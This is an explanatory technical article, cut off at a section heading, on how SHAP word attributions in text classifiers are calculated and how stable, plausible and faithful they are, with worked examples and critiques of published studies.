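# Stability and plausibility of SHAP word attributions in text classifiers

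## What does a SHAP value say about a word in a sentence?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. In a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as positive and negative film reviews, the inputs are words. Each word gets a number, which is positive if the word raised the model's output for the class in question and negative if it lowered it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. It uses arithmetic that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for splitting a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the words correspond to the team members and the model's output to the winnings.

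Developers often check a classifier by colouring the words of a sentence by their SHAP scores and seeing whether the strongly coloured words are the ones a person would have picked. If "time" or "period" is strongly coloured in a film review, or one word's score is far larger than all the others, they often conclude that the model is weak or that it has learned a spurious feature, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without bearing on it. Whether that follows depends first on what the score measures. Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of classifier. Transformers about the size of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, process each word in the context of the others. Word-count models give each word a fixed weight and add up the weights.

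### The formula, and three words worked through

Let N be the set of words in a sentence, n their number, and v(S) the model's output when only the words in S are present. The SHAP value of word i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when word i is added to the words in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the words of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when word i is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added one at a time to an empty text.

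The output for the empty text, v(∅), is the base value. In any single order the movements lead from the base value to the full prediction, so they add up to the difference between the two, and their averages do too:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

The SHAP values for an input sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that combine it with two further conditions. First, a feature missing from the input must score zero. Second, if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, that feature's score must not fall. The theorem is a reason to prefer SHAP to ad hoc scores, but it takes as given the function v, which assigns a value to each subset of features, and v can be defined in more than one way.

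Take the fragment "not good time" and an invented sentiment model. Its output is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the positive class; zero means an even chance. The base value is 0. "Good" alone gives 2, "not" alone gives −0.5, and the two together give −1.5. "Time" adds 0.6 to every combination. Three words have six orders:

| Order of arrival | not | good | time |
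|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, time | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| not, time, good | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| time, not, good | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| good, not, time | −3.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| good, time, not | −3.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| time, good, not | −3.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−2.0** | **+0.5** | **+0.6** |

The averages sum to −0.9, the output for the whole fragment. The neutral word "time" scores higher than "good", but the calculation is correct. This model adds 0.6 for "time" wherever it occurs, while "good" adds 2 without "not" and subtracts 1 with it, for an average of 0.5. A word can therefore have a low score even when it has large effects in opposite directions.

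A SHAP value also does not measure the effect of deleting the word. Deleting "good" from the full fragment raises the output from −0.9 to +0.1, although the SHAP value of "good" is positive. Deletion corresponds to only one of the changes in the table, the one where "good" is added last.

### What it means for a word to be absent

The Shapley formula needs the classifier's outputs for texts with words missing, but most classifiers have no way to represent a missing word, so something has to take its place. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that the choice of replacement is often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based explanation.

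The usual way to hide a word from a transformer is to mask it. The SHAP library replaces the word with the mask token of the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the words and word-pieces (tokens) that the model operates on. If the tokenizer has no mask token, the library uses an ellipsis. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a padding token, the filler that normally brings short texts up to a standard length. With masking, the base value is the model's output for a text in which every word is hidden.

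A word's SHAP value depends a good deal on what replaces the word when it is removed. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation, runs DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on "I like this movie." The full sentence gets 5.16 in log-odds. With "like" and "this" replaced by mask tokens, the output is 0.60; with a single ellipsis in their place, it is 4.22. Removing the same two words therefore lowers the output by either 4.56 or 0.94, depending on the replacement. Neither figure is the true one, because nobody writes a review that says "I movie." and the classifier is extrapolating in both cases. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models on tasks that include medical triage, provides similar evidence. Replacing words with mask tokens lowered comprehensiveness, a measure of how far the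 output falls when the highest-scored words are removed, and the audit attributes this to placeholders unlike the models' normal input.

Word-count models are treated differently because their inputs are numbers, typically TF-IDF values. A TF-IDF value is the count of a word in the text, scaled down if the word is common across all texts. To make a feature absent, the explainer replaces its value with the values it takes in a background sample, which is a set of reference texts, and averages the model's outputs. The base value is the average output over the background, and a different background gives different SHAP values for the same sentence. Setting absent counts to zero is equivalent to using one empty text as the background.

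Swapping in background values one feature at a time ignores the fact that some words tend to occur together. Suppose a model has a weight for "Python" and none for "Monty". The swap gives "Monty" a score of exactly zero. A conditional version, which averages only over texts that fit the words still present, gives "Monty" some credit because its presence makes "Python" likely. The SHAP documentation describes the swap as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns it into the swap. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. The swap is better for testing whether a model relies on "time", because under the conditional version a word can score without the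 model using it.

### How the values are calculated

A thirty-word sentence has about a billion subsets of words, so software has to approximate SHAP values unless the text is short or the model is simple. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sort 24 algorithms by two decisions: how to remove a feature and how to estimate the values. Choosing an estimator settles only the second, so two people who both "used SHAP" may have made either decision differently.

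KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It draws partial versions of the text, runs the model on each, and fits one coefficient per word so that the coefficients of the words present add up, as nearly as possible, to the output. Each partial text with k of the n words carries the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

which favours nearly empty and nearly complete texts. In a thirty-word sentence the one-word texts together carry almost eight times the weight of all the fifteen-word texts. With every subset in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. They need not fit well. For "not good time" the scores reproduce two of the six partial texts between empty and full and miss the other four by 1.5 log-odds each, because no set of fixed word scores can express a negation. With only a sample of subsets there is sampling error on top, and Yang and colleagues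 found that the ranking of words for a BERT classifier could change markedly with the random seed. A default setting deserves attention as well. Since version 0.47.0 the SHAP library's KernelSHAP selects ten features per explanation unless told otherwise, so a zero may only mean that a word did not make the cut.

Permutation sampling follows the table above more literally. It takes a random order, adds the words one by one, does the same in reverse order, and averages over as many of these pairs as time allows. Because each pass runs from the empty text to the full one, the values always add up correctly, even when the individual scores are still rough. By the formula in the SHAP documentation, one pair takes 62 model runs for thirty words with a single stand-in text. One pair is enough if no interaction involves more than two words, which *Shapley Values* (2025) proves for paired versions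 of both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. "Not good time" meets this condition, so the order "not, good, time" and its reverse already give the exact values of −2.0, +0.5 and +0.6. A phrase like "not very good", where three words may act jointly, can need more pairs.

The partition explainer, which the library's transformer examples use, arranges the text as a tree of word groups. It divides the credit between the two largest branches, then divides each branch's credit among its parts, and so on down the tree. The results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but treat the words in another branch as a block that enters or leaves together. According to the SHAP documentation, the computing time for exact values grows only with the square of the number of words if the tree is balanced, and for linear models the results equal the ordinary Shapley values. For other models,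 the results can depend on the tree.

When the number of model evaluations is limited, the explainer stops before it reaches single words. SHAP's *text plot* documentation, which covers the coloured display, includes a review in which 157 consecutive tokens have one joint score of −0.086. When the library totals scores over many reviews, it gives every token in a large group an equal share of the group's score. Dividing the −0.775 for "Many of the jokes fall flat." this way gives −0.11 per token, the same for "of" as for "flat".

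Linear models need no sampling. If the output is a weighted sum of features, and absent features take background values, the SHAP value has a closed form:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

Here β is the word's weight, x its value in this text and x̄ its average in the background. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* applies this formula to TF-IDF features of film reviews, with a model that classifies 85 per cent of test reviews correctly. Words missing from a review also get scores, which surprises many users. For example, if "bad" has a weight of −3 and a background average of 0.02, a review without "bad" gets +0.06 for it. In the documentation's example, missing words are often as important as those present. Masking scores only the words in the text, because those are the only words it can hide.

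### Probability and log-odds

A classifier's output can go into the formula as a probability or as log-odds, and the scores come out in the same unit. The sentiment example in the SHAP documentation does both for the opening of one review:

| | Base value | Output | "good" | "as Babylon 5 is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.437 | 0.924 | +0.268 | +0.068 |
| Log-odds | −0.253 | 2.50 | +1.422 | +1.206 |

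The base values and outputs can be converted directly between probability and log-odds, but the word scores cannot. In probability, "good" has about four times the score of "as Babylon 5 is" (the sum of two chunks on that scale), while in log-odds the two scores are close. The probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1, so an extra 0.6 in log-odds moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.65, but from 0.98 only to 0.99. A word's score in probability units therefore depends heavily on how close the output already was to 0 or 1 before the word was added.

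The documentation recommends log-odds because probabilities are not additive and log-odds make the scores sum correctly. This is imprecise, since Shapley values sum correctly on any scale. A better argument is that many classifiers, including logistic regression, add up evidence in log-odds before converting the total to a probability, so an effect that is constant inside the model stays constant in the explanation. In probabilities, the three scores are −0.39 for "not", +0.06 for "good" and +0.12 for "time". The score for "time", a neutral word, is a fifth higher than the score for "good" in log-odds but nearly double it in probabilities, although the model is the same. Anyone who calls a score extreme therefore has to give its unit.

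### Stable, plausible, faithful

An explanation can be called good because it is stable, plausible or faithful. Stability is how little the scores change under a change that should not matter, such as using a different random seed, a different background sample or a retrained copy of the model. A claim of stability is meaningful only if it specifies that change. Plausibility is how well the scores agree with what a human reader would count as evidence for the label. Faithfulness is how well they reflect what the model actually relies on.

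An explanation can be stable, plausible or faithful to the model without being the other two. A program that always gives all the credit to the final full stop is completely stable under any seed, background or retraining, but readers would find its scores implausible, and the scores carry no information about the model. If the program instead picks one of the sentence's sentiment-laden words at random, without using the model, each explanation looks sensible but the next run gives a different one. Faithfulness can also occur alone. If a classifier relies on "time" after one training run and on "period" after the next, with the same accuracy, an exact calculation describes each model correctly, even though the results change with retraining and readers find them odd.

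People most often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They name Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that blur the two. This criticism is partly fair. Lundberg and Lee did test SHAP by its agreement with people, but those people knew the model, which gave a sickness score of 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both together. When both are present, SHAP gives each symptom 1. Agreement with people who know such a simple rule is some evidence of faithfulness, but agreement would not be the same evidence for a transformer, because no participant could know its inner workings.

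The review in the sentiment example shows how easily a plausible score misleads when a word is read outside its sentence. The reviewer complains about cheap cardboard sets and stilted dialogues, but DistilBERT gives the review a 0.92 probability of being positive. "Good" looks reasonable at the top of a list of scores, but in the review it is part of a remark about other people, those "who think Babylon 5 is good sci-fi", so it isn't evidence that the reviewer's own opinion is positive.

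Faithfulness tests remove the highest-scored words and measure how far the model's output falls. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, which scored plausibility separately, found that KernelSHAP and a log-odds Shapley variant clearly beat the simple method of deleting one word at a time on such tests. This favours SHAP, but the tests also remove words, as SHAP does, so they depend on the same choice of stand-in for the removed words.

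Stability is less closely tied to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes a model reasons similarly on similar inputs with similar outputs, and therefore treats explanations that differ between such inputs as unfaithful. They add that this assumption is hard to apply to language, where inputs change by whole words rather than by small degrees. In the invented model, adding "not" before "good time" changes the output from 2.6 to −0.9 and the score of "good" from 2.0 to 0.5. A faithful explanation has to change between these texts, even though they differ by only one word.

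## How much should a word's SHAP value vary from sentence to sentence?

How much a word's SHAP value should vary depends on the kind of model. In a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, the value is β(x − x̄), and only x, the word's TF-IDF value in the sentence, changes from sentence to sentence. "Great" therefore gets the same score in "a great film" and "not a great film" if its TF-IDF value is the same in both. A transformer that has learned negation should give it different scores, as the invented model did for "good".

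For the linear model, the variation can be calculated in advance. Over the sentences that contain a word, the mean SHAP value is β times the word's average x in those sentences minus x̄, with the subtraction done first. The standard deviation is |β| times the standard deviation of x. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean cancels β except for its sign, so the size of the relative spread depends on the texts and not on what the model learned about the word.

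Much of that spread comes from text length. Software commonly scales each text's TF-IDF values so that their squares sum to one, which makes a single "great" count for more in a tweet than in a long review. If the word has a weight of 4 and a background average of 0.01, a TF-IDF value of 0.50 in a tweet gives a SHAP value of +1.96, while 0.06 in a long review gives +0.20. The second score is about a tenth of the first, even though the word's weight in the model is the same.

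The sign varies less. It matches the sign of the weight whenever x exceeds x̄. This is nearly always true of a rare word, because most background texts contribute zero to its average. A common word such as "time" can be an exception. If its weight is 0.5, its background average is 0.03 and its feature value in a long review is 0.02, its SHAP value is −0.005 despite the positive weight. Such reversals are tiny, since a word with a positive weight cannot score below −βx̄. A large reversal points to a mistake in the analysis, such as mixing up the classes.

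### One word in many sentences

No such formula exists for a transformer, so the variation has to be measured. The simplest way is to collect every test sentence that contains the word, compute its SHAP value in each, and report the count, the mean, the standard deviation and the share of positive values.

The scores must all use the same unit, the same masking and the same output class. In SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example*, a BERT model sorts sentences into six emotions, so each word has six SHAP values, and averaging them would be meaningless. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the pieces' scores must be summed. Separating a word's senses also helps, since "period" in "period drama" and in "a period of calm" may have little in common.

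Holistic AI's *Stability Metrics* also include a ready-made measure of how consistent a single feature's importance is across instances. It normalises each instance's scores first. If that normalisation depends on the other words, "great" can appear to weaken merely because the sentence contains another strong word, so the raw log-odds scores are worth keeping.

The number of sentences shows how far to trust the other figures. If a word scores above zero in 55 per cent of 40 sentences, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 40 to 70 per cent. Because the interval includes 50 per cent, 40 sentences are too few to tell whether the word usually scores above zero.

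The spread between sentences also includes calculation noise from sampling, so some of it would be there even if context had no effect. Running the explainer several times on the same sentence gives an estimate of this noise. A catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the variance of feature weights between runs among the usual measures. If the noise is independent of the sentence, the variances add:

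$$s^2_{\text{between sentences}}=s^2_{\text{context}}+s^2_{\text{reruns}}$$

This holds for one run per sentence. Averaging R runs per sentence divides the last term by R.

The following example is constructed. It gives invented SHAP values, in log-odds, for "great" and "time" in eight sentences each:

| Sentence with "great" | Value | Sentence with "time" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great cast. | +2.1 | A good time for everyone. | +0.3 |
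| Great songs. | +1.9 | A waste of time. | −0.2 |
| The acting is great. | +2.2 | I saw it for the third time. | +0.4 |
| A great idea, badly filmed. | +1.6 | This time there are jokes. | +0.1 |
| Great fun for children. | +1.8 | Time moves slowly here. | −0.1 |
| Not a great film. | +0.4 | The best film of its time. | +0.3 |
| It could have been great. | −0.3 | It takes its time. | −0.2 |
| Great, another sequel. | +0.7 | Set in a time of war. | +0.2 |

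Suppose that repeated runs on one sentence have a standard deviation of 0.20 for either word. The summary is then:

| | "great" | "time" |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 8 | 8 |
| Mean | +1.30 | +0.10 |
| Standard deviation between sentences | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Share positive | 88% | 63% |
| Standard deviation between reruns | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of variance due to reruns | 5% | 70% |

The SHAP value of "great" varies almost four times as much as that of "time", but nearly all of that variation comes from context. In the five sentences of plain praise, its values average +1.92 with a standard deviation of 0.24, which is close to the noise. In the three sentences with negation, regret or sarcasm, they average +0.27. A model that gave "great" its overall average of +1.30 in all eight sentences would look more stable but would be worse at classifying reviews.

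For "time", the spread between sentences is barely larger than the noise. If context had no effect, there would still be about a 20% probability of a spread at least this large. The negative score in "a waste of time" is no larger than the one in "It takes its time", and another run might reverse the sign of either, even though a negative score seems sensible for the first phrase. Averaging 16 runs per sentence would cut the noise to 0.05, and only then would it be worth asking why "time" scores differently in different sentences.

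The comparison with reruns separates calculation noise from the model's behaviour, but it can't show whether that behaviour is reasonable. The SHAP value of "great" might fall because the word follows "not" or because the director's name changed, and both count as effects of context. Telling them apart requires reading the sentences where the word's value is highest and lowest, or editing a sentence and checking how the value changes.

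### The Explanation Stability Score

Some researchers want one number for a whole model instead of four for each word. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, propose the Explanation Stability Score (ESS). They put the SHAP values of each text in a list, or vector, and compute the cosine similarity of the vectors for two texts with the same label:

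$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are opposites. The ESS is the average over all same-label pairs. Sakib and colleagues calculated it for BERT, DistilBERT and a related transformer, RoBERTa, on sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDB). They then replaced words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, each with a probability of 20 per cent, and calculated it again. On the test data they found:

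| Model | SST-2, original | SST-2, synonyms | IMDB, original | IMDB, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Sakib and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as consistent reasoning and a score near 0 as unstable reasoning. By that interpretation, all three models are unstable, and DistilBERT has almost no consistency. But vectors from different sentences do not refer to the same words, and the paper does not explain how their entries are matched. It describes padding the inputs, which suggests that entries are matched by position, so that the third token of one sentence is compared with the third token of the other.

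Matching by position can miss perfect agreement. Suppose SHAP splits all the credit equally between "great" and "clever" in both "Great songs and a clever script" and "The script is clever and the songs great". The credit is at positions 1 and 5 in the first sentence and 4 and 8 in the second, so the cosine is zero. Matching by vocabulary, with one entry per vocabulary word, would fix this example but not the general problem. "Great songs" and "superb acting" share no words, so their cosine would be zero too, however consistently the model treats praise.

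Position matching can also produce a positive score without any consistency. Suppose every token's score is an independent random draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For two long sentences of equal length, the expected cosine is then roughly

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

The mean SHAP value is usually not zero, because the values add up to the prediction minus the base value, and that total tends to have the same sign for texts with the same label. A mean of 0.35σ is enough to give an ESS of 0.11, which is BERT's score on SST-2. DistilBERT's score of 0.006 needs a mean of only 0.08σ, so it may just reflect positive and negative SHAP values that nearly cancel. If one sentence has 9 tokens and the other 25, padding the shorter one with zeros lowers the expected cosine by a further 40 per cent. A low ESS is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons inconsistently, and differences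 in ESS between models may be due more to their base values than to how they treat words.

The synonym experiment also never compares a text with its own altered version. The paper's algorithm calculates one average ESS from pairs of original texts and another from pairs of altered texts. The fall from 0.110 to 0.095 is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but it does not measure how much any explanation changed. A direct comparison would also be easier to interpret, because replacing a word usually leaves the other words in place. Even the paper's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that DistilBERT's explanations are more robust to rewording, because DistilBERT's unrounded score on SST-2 falls by 23 per cent, against 14 per cent for BERT.

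Sakib and colleagues also report a fidelity score, which they define in two ways. Their methods section defines it as the average fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the five tokens with the largest SHAP values. Their description of the experiments defines it as a correlation between summed SHAP values and the model's output. BERT's fidelity on SST-2 is 0.020, which is either a fall of two percentage points, very little for a short sentence, or a correlation close to zero. On either definition, the SHAP values look like a poor guide to what the model relies on. They came from KernelSHAP with only 100 evaluations per text, and Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the explainer also affects the ESS.

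Texts with the same label may not need similar explanations, even if SHAP values are calculated perfectly. One review may be positive because of the acting and another because of the jokes. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) object to earlier stability measures because similar predictions can come from different reasoning. They instead test whether pairs of texts that produce similar internal activations in the network also get similar explanations. Their models were BERT and two older kinds of neural network, and their methods included Shapley sampling and LIME, a regression method like KernelSHAP but with different weights. They found low to moderate correlations for LIME and the gradient-based methods.

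We have more reason to expect similar explanations for two texts when the model processes them similarly than when they only share a label. But Atanasova and colleagues still subtract one text's scores from another's, so the problem of matching words between texts remains. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing explanations of the same text across retrained models, where each score is compared with scores for the same word.

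### Changing a few words

A small edit to a sentence leaves most of its words in place, so their attributions can be compared before and after. The usual test is to search for an edit that preserves the meaning and the predicted class but changes the attributions as much as possible. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) automates this search. The method sets each word's vector to zero in turn and ranks the words by how much the attributions change. It then goes down the ranking, uses a language model to generate substitutes that fit the context, and keeps a substitute only if it preserves the class and moves the attributions further from the original ones.

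In one example, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The classifier still labels the sentence negative, with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new attributions is −0.05. A correlation over only five tokens (counting the full stop) can shift a lot when one of them changes, so this result may be less alarming than it looks. In another example, a sports headline about "the week" and "the streak" becomes one about "the playoffs" and "the steelers". The correlation is 0.02, but the edit added the name of a football team, so an explanation that attributes much of the "Sports" prediction to "steelers" may be right.

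Ivankay and colleagues tested attention and two gradient-based methods, not SHAP, so their results may not apply to SHAP. A gradient is the slope of the output as the input changes. In networks with piecewise linear outputs, the slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the joins. Sarpong and Commey explain that a small step across a join can change a gradient-based attribution abruptly while the prediction hardly changes. SHAP uses differences between outputs, which do not jump in this way. Ivankay and colleagues also searched for the worst edit they could find, so their results do not describe an ordinary rewording.

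Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, add a control that any such test needs. Before editing any text, they measured how much LIME explanations of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT changed when only the number of sampled partial texts changed. Average similarity to the default explanation fell by 16 to 28.5 per cent, depending on the dataset, so only a larger change can count as an effect of the edit. They also excluded the highest-scored words from editing, since replacing one automatically changes the top of the list. Even so, in a patient's description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh without changing the predicted diagnosis.

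How unstable an explanation looks depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with heartburn whose description changes from "vomit" to "puked" and from "a lot" to "a lots". The similarity of the two LIME explanations ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. One common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in both. It counts "vomit" and "puked" as a complete mismatch, even if they have the same rank and nearly the same score.

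In their 2025 experiments on explanations of DistilBERT's predictions, Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity between explanations below a threshold. With the Jaccard index and a threshold of 50 per cent, attacks succeeded on 88 per cent of tweets and 98 per cent of symptom descriptions. Giving credit for synonyms reduced those figures to 0 and 8 per cent, so most of the apparent instability came from counting replaced words as missing. The equivalent precaution for SHAP is to pair each replaced word with its substitute and compare their scores before computing any top-k overlap.

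### The model or the explanation method?

A change in attributions that remains after these controls could come from the classifier or from the method that explains it. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two by adding noise to the word vectors, where it passes through the classifier before reaching the explanation method, and to the output probabilities, where it affects only the explanation method. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling on BERT and two older kinds of network, with four datasets of reviews, news and questions.

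Noise in the word vectors changed the word ranking and reduced the overlap of the top five words, but noise in the output probabilities changed neither, at any level. Tang and colleagues conclude that the classifier is the main source of unstable explanations.

The result for output noise may follow from the arithmetic, however. They add a random amount ε to the probability of each class and divide by the new total so that the probabilities sum to one. If the same random amounts apply to every partial version of a text, they cancel when the Shapley formula subtracts one output from another:

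$$\tilde v(S\cup\{i\})-\tilde v(S)=\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{1+\sum_k \varepsilon_k}$$

Every word's score is divided by the same number, so the ranking cannot change as long as that number is positive. If each partial text had its own noise instead, the ranking should have changed greatly, because the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1 and probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The ranking didn't change at all, which suggests that all the partial texts shared the same noise. In that case, the experiment could not have found a fault in the explanation method.

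Tang and colleagues' second argument is based on the condition number of LIME's regression, which limits how much the regression can magnify errors in the outputs. In their simulations, it was between 5 and 7 for 20-word texts, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 30 as stable. This is reasonable support for LIME, but the figure doesn't apply to KernelSHAP, which weights the partial texts differently.

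Better support for their conclusion comes from a theorem. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a limit on how far exact Shapley values can move when the input moves from x to x′:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le 2\sqrt{d}\;L\;\|x-x'\|$$

Here d is the number of features and L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The bound applies when absent features take fixed or background values; the conditional version of SHAP has a looser bound. If the model's output changes slowly everywhere, its exact SHAP values must change slowly too. Lin and colleagues also trained networks on wine-quality data and images of digits. When they penalized large weights, which tends to lower L, the Shapley values became more stable under small input changes.

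The theorem is less reassuring for text than it seems. Its input has to be the word vectors, and replacing "press" with "hit" may change the vector a lot even though a reader barely notices. Lin and colleagues also describe their bounds as often overly conservative. The theorem covers only exact SHAP values, so it doesn't limit the noise from sampling.

Attributions can change while the prediction stays the same because SHAP values depend on the outputs for all the partial texts, and the prediction is only one of those outputs. Suppose "nice" replaces "good" in the earlier example, "not good time". The invented model gives "nice" alone 1 instead of 2, but it gives "not nice" the same −1.5 as "not good", and "time" still adds 0.6 everywhere. The full output remains −0.9, but the exact SHAP value of the adjective falls from +0.5 to 0, and that of "not" changes from −2.0 to −1.5.

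These values are exact, so the difference is not estimation error. It comes entirely from the model's outputs for texts with the adjective but without "not", which the user never entered. To check for the same effect in a real classifier, a user can run the explainer several times on each version of the sentence, with the same settings, and compare the averages. If the averages differ by clearly more than the remaining noise, the next step is to compare the model's outputs for matching partial texts. In this example, that comparison would show that "nice" alone scores 1 and "good" alone scores 2.

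## How much of a SHAP value is calculation error, and when is an extreme value real?

If a model is deterministic, its exact SHAP values stay the same as long as the text, masking and output scale do. Any difference between two runs of an explainer under these conditions is calculation error. This error can be larger than the SHAP values themselves when the text is long and the explainer uses a small number of model evaluations.

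### Why long texts need sampling

A text of n words has 2ⁿ − 2 partial texts between the empty one and the full one. KernelSHAP runs the model on all of them if its budget of model runs is large enough (*RelShap*, 2026), and the result is then exact. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2024) gives the recommended budget as 2n + 2,048, which is enough for a text of 11 words (2,046 partial texts) but not for one of 12 (4,094).

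Each additional word doubles the work of computing exact SHAP values. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, BERT took about two minutes to process 8,000 partial texts of a restaurant review on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, exact values would take about four and a half hours for a 20-word text and six months for a 30-word text.

In permutation sampling, a word's estimated SHAP value has sampling error only if the word's effect depends on other words. In the invented example "not good time", "not" adds −0.5 in half of the orders and −3.5 in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1.5 over single orders. The average over m independent random orders has a standard error of 1.5/√m, which is 0.3 for 25 orders and 0.15 for 100, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The word "time" adds 0.6 in every order, so its estimate has no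 sampling error.

Sampled KernelSHAP also gives exact values if the model adds a fixed amount for each feature and the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the coefficients, as *Shapley Values* shows. A logistic regression on word counts is additive in this way in log-odds but not in probability, because the conversion makes each word's effect depend on the rest of the text. A transformer is generally not additive on either scale.

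### Rerunning KernelSHAP on BERT

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements for text. They explained two BERT classifiers, one that sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative and one for MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each dataset, they ran every estimator with five random seeds on 500 texts with balanced labels. They then compared each pair of runs by Spearman rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) and by the number of top-five tokens the two runs shared.

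| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top 5 | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top 5 | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
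| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 samples, a common choice in earlier research, two KernelSHAP runs on the same Yelp review agreed on about one of the five most important tokens. Finding "time" in the top five once would therefore give little reason to expect it there in a second run. With 2,000 samples, the correlation on Yelp was still below 0.40, the level that Yang and colleagues treat as moderate.

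A setting of 25 for permutation sampling means 25 complete token orders. Each order needs about one model run per token, or roughly 5,000 runs in total for a 200-token review, so the setting is not comparable with 25 KernelSHAP samples. On Yelp, permutation sampling kept the whole ranking much more stable than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, but KernelSHAP kept slightly more of the top five and took a third less time. On MNLI, KernelSHAP did at least as well on both stability measures and was faster.

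Fewer orders may be enough for long reviews. In another test on Yelp, Yang and colleagues used permutation sampling with 25 orders as the reference. Values from five orders correlated at 0.69 with this reference, compared with 0.70 for KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples. If computing time is proportional to the number of orders, five orders take about 37 seconds, while KernelSHAP takes 123.

Rankings were less stable for longer texts on both datasets, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to short phrases with a large effect on the label. A long text contains many phrases, so a sample of fixed size is more likely to miss the word combinations that strongly affect the label.

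The noise also makes explanations less faithful. When Yang and colleagues masked the highest-scored tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell less with scores from 200 KernelSHAP samples than with scores from the slower settings.

### How small errors reshuffle a ranking

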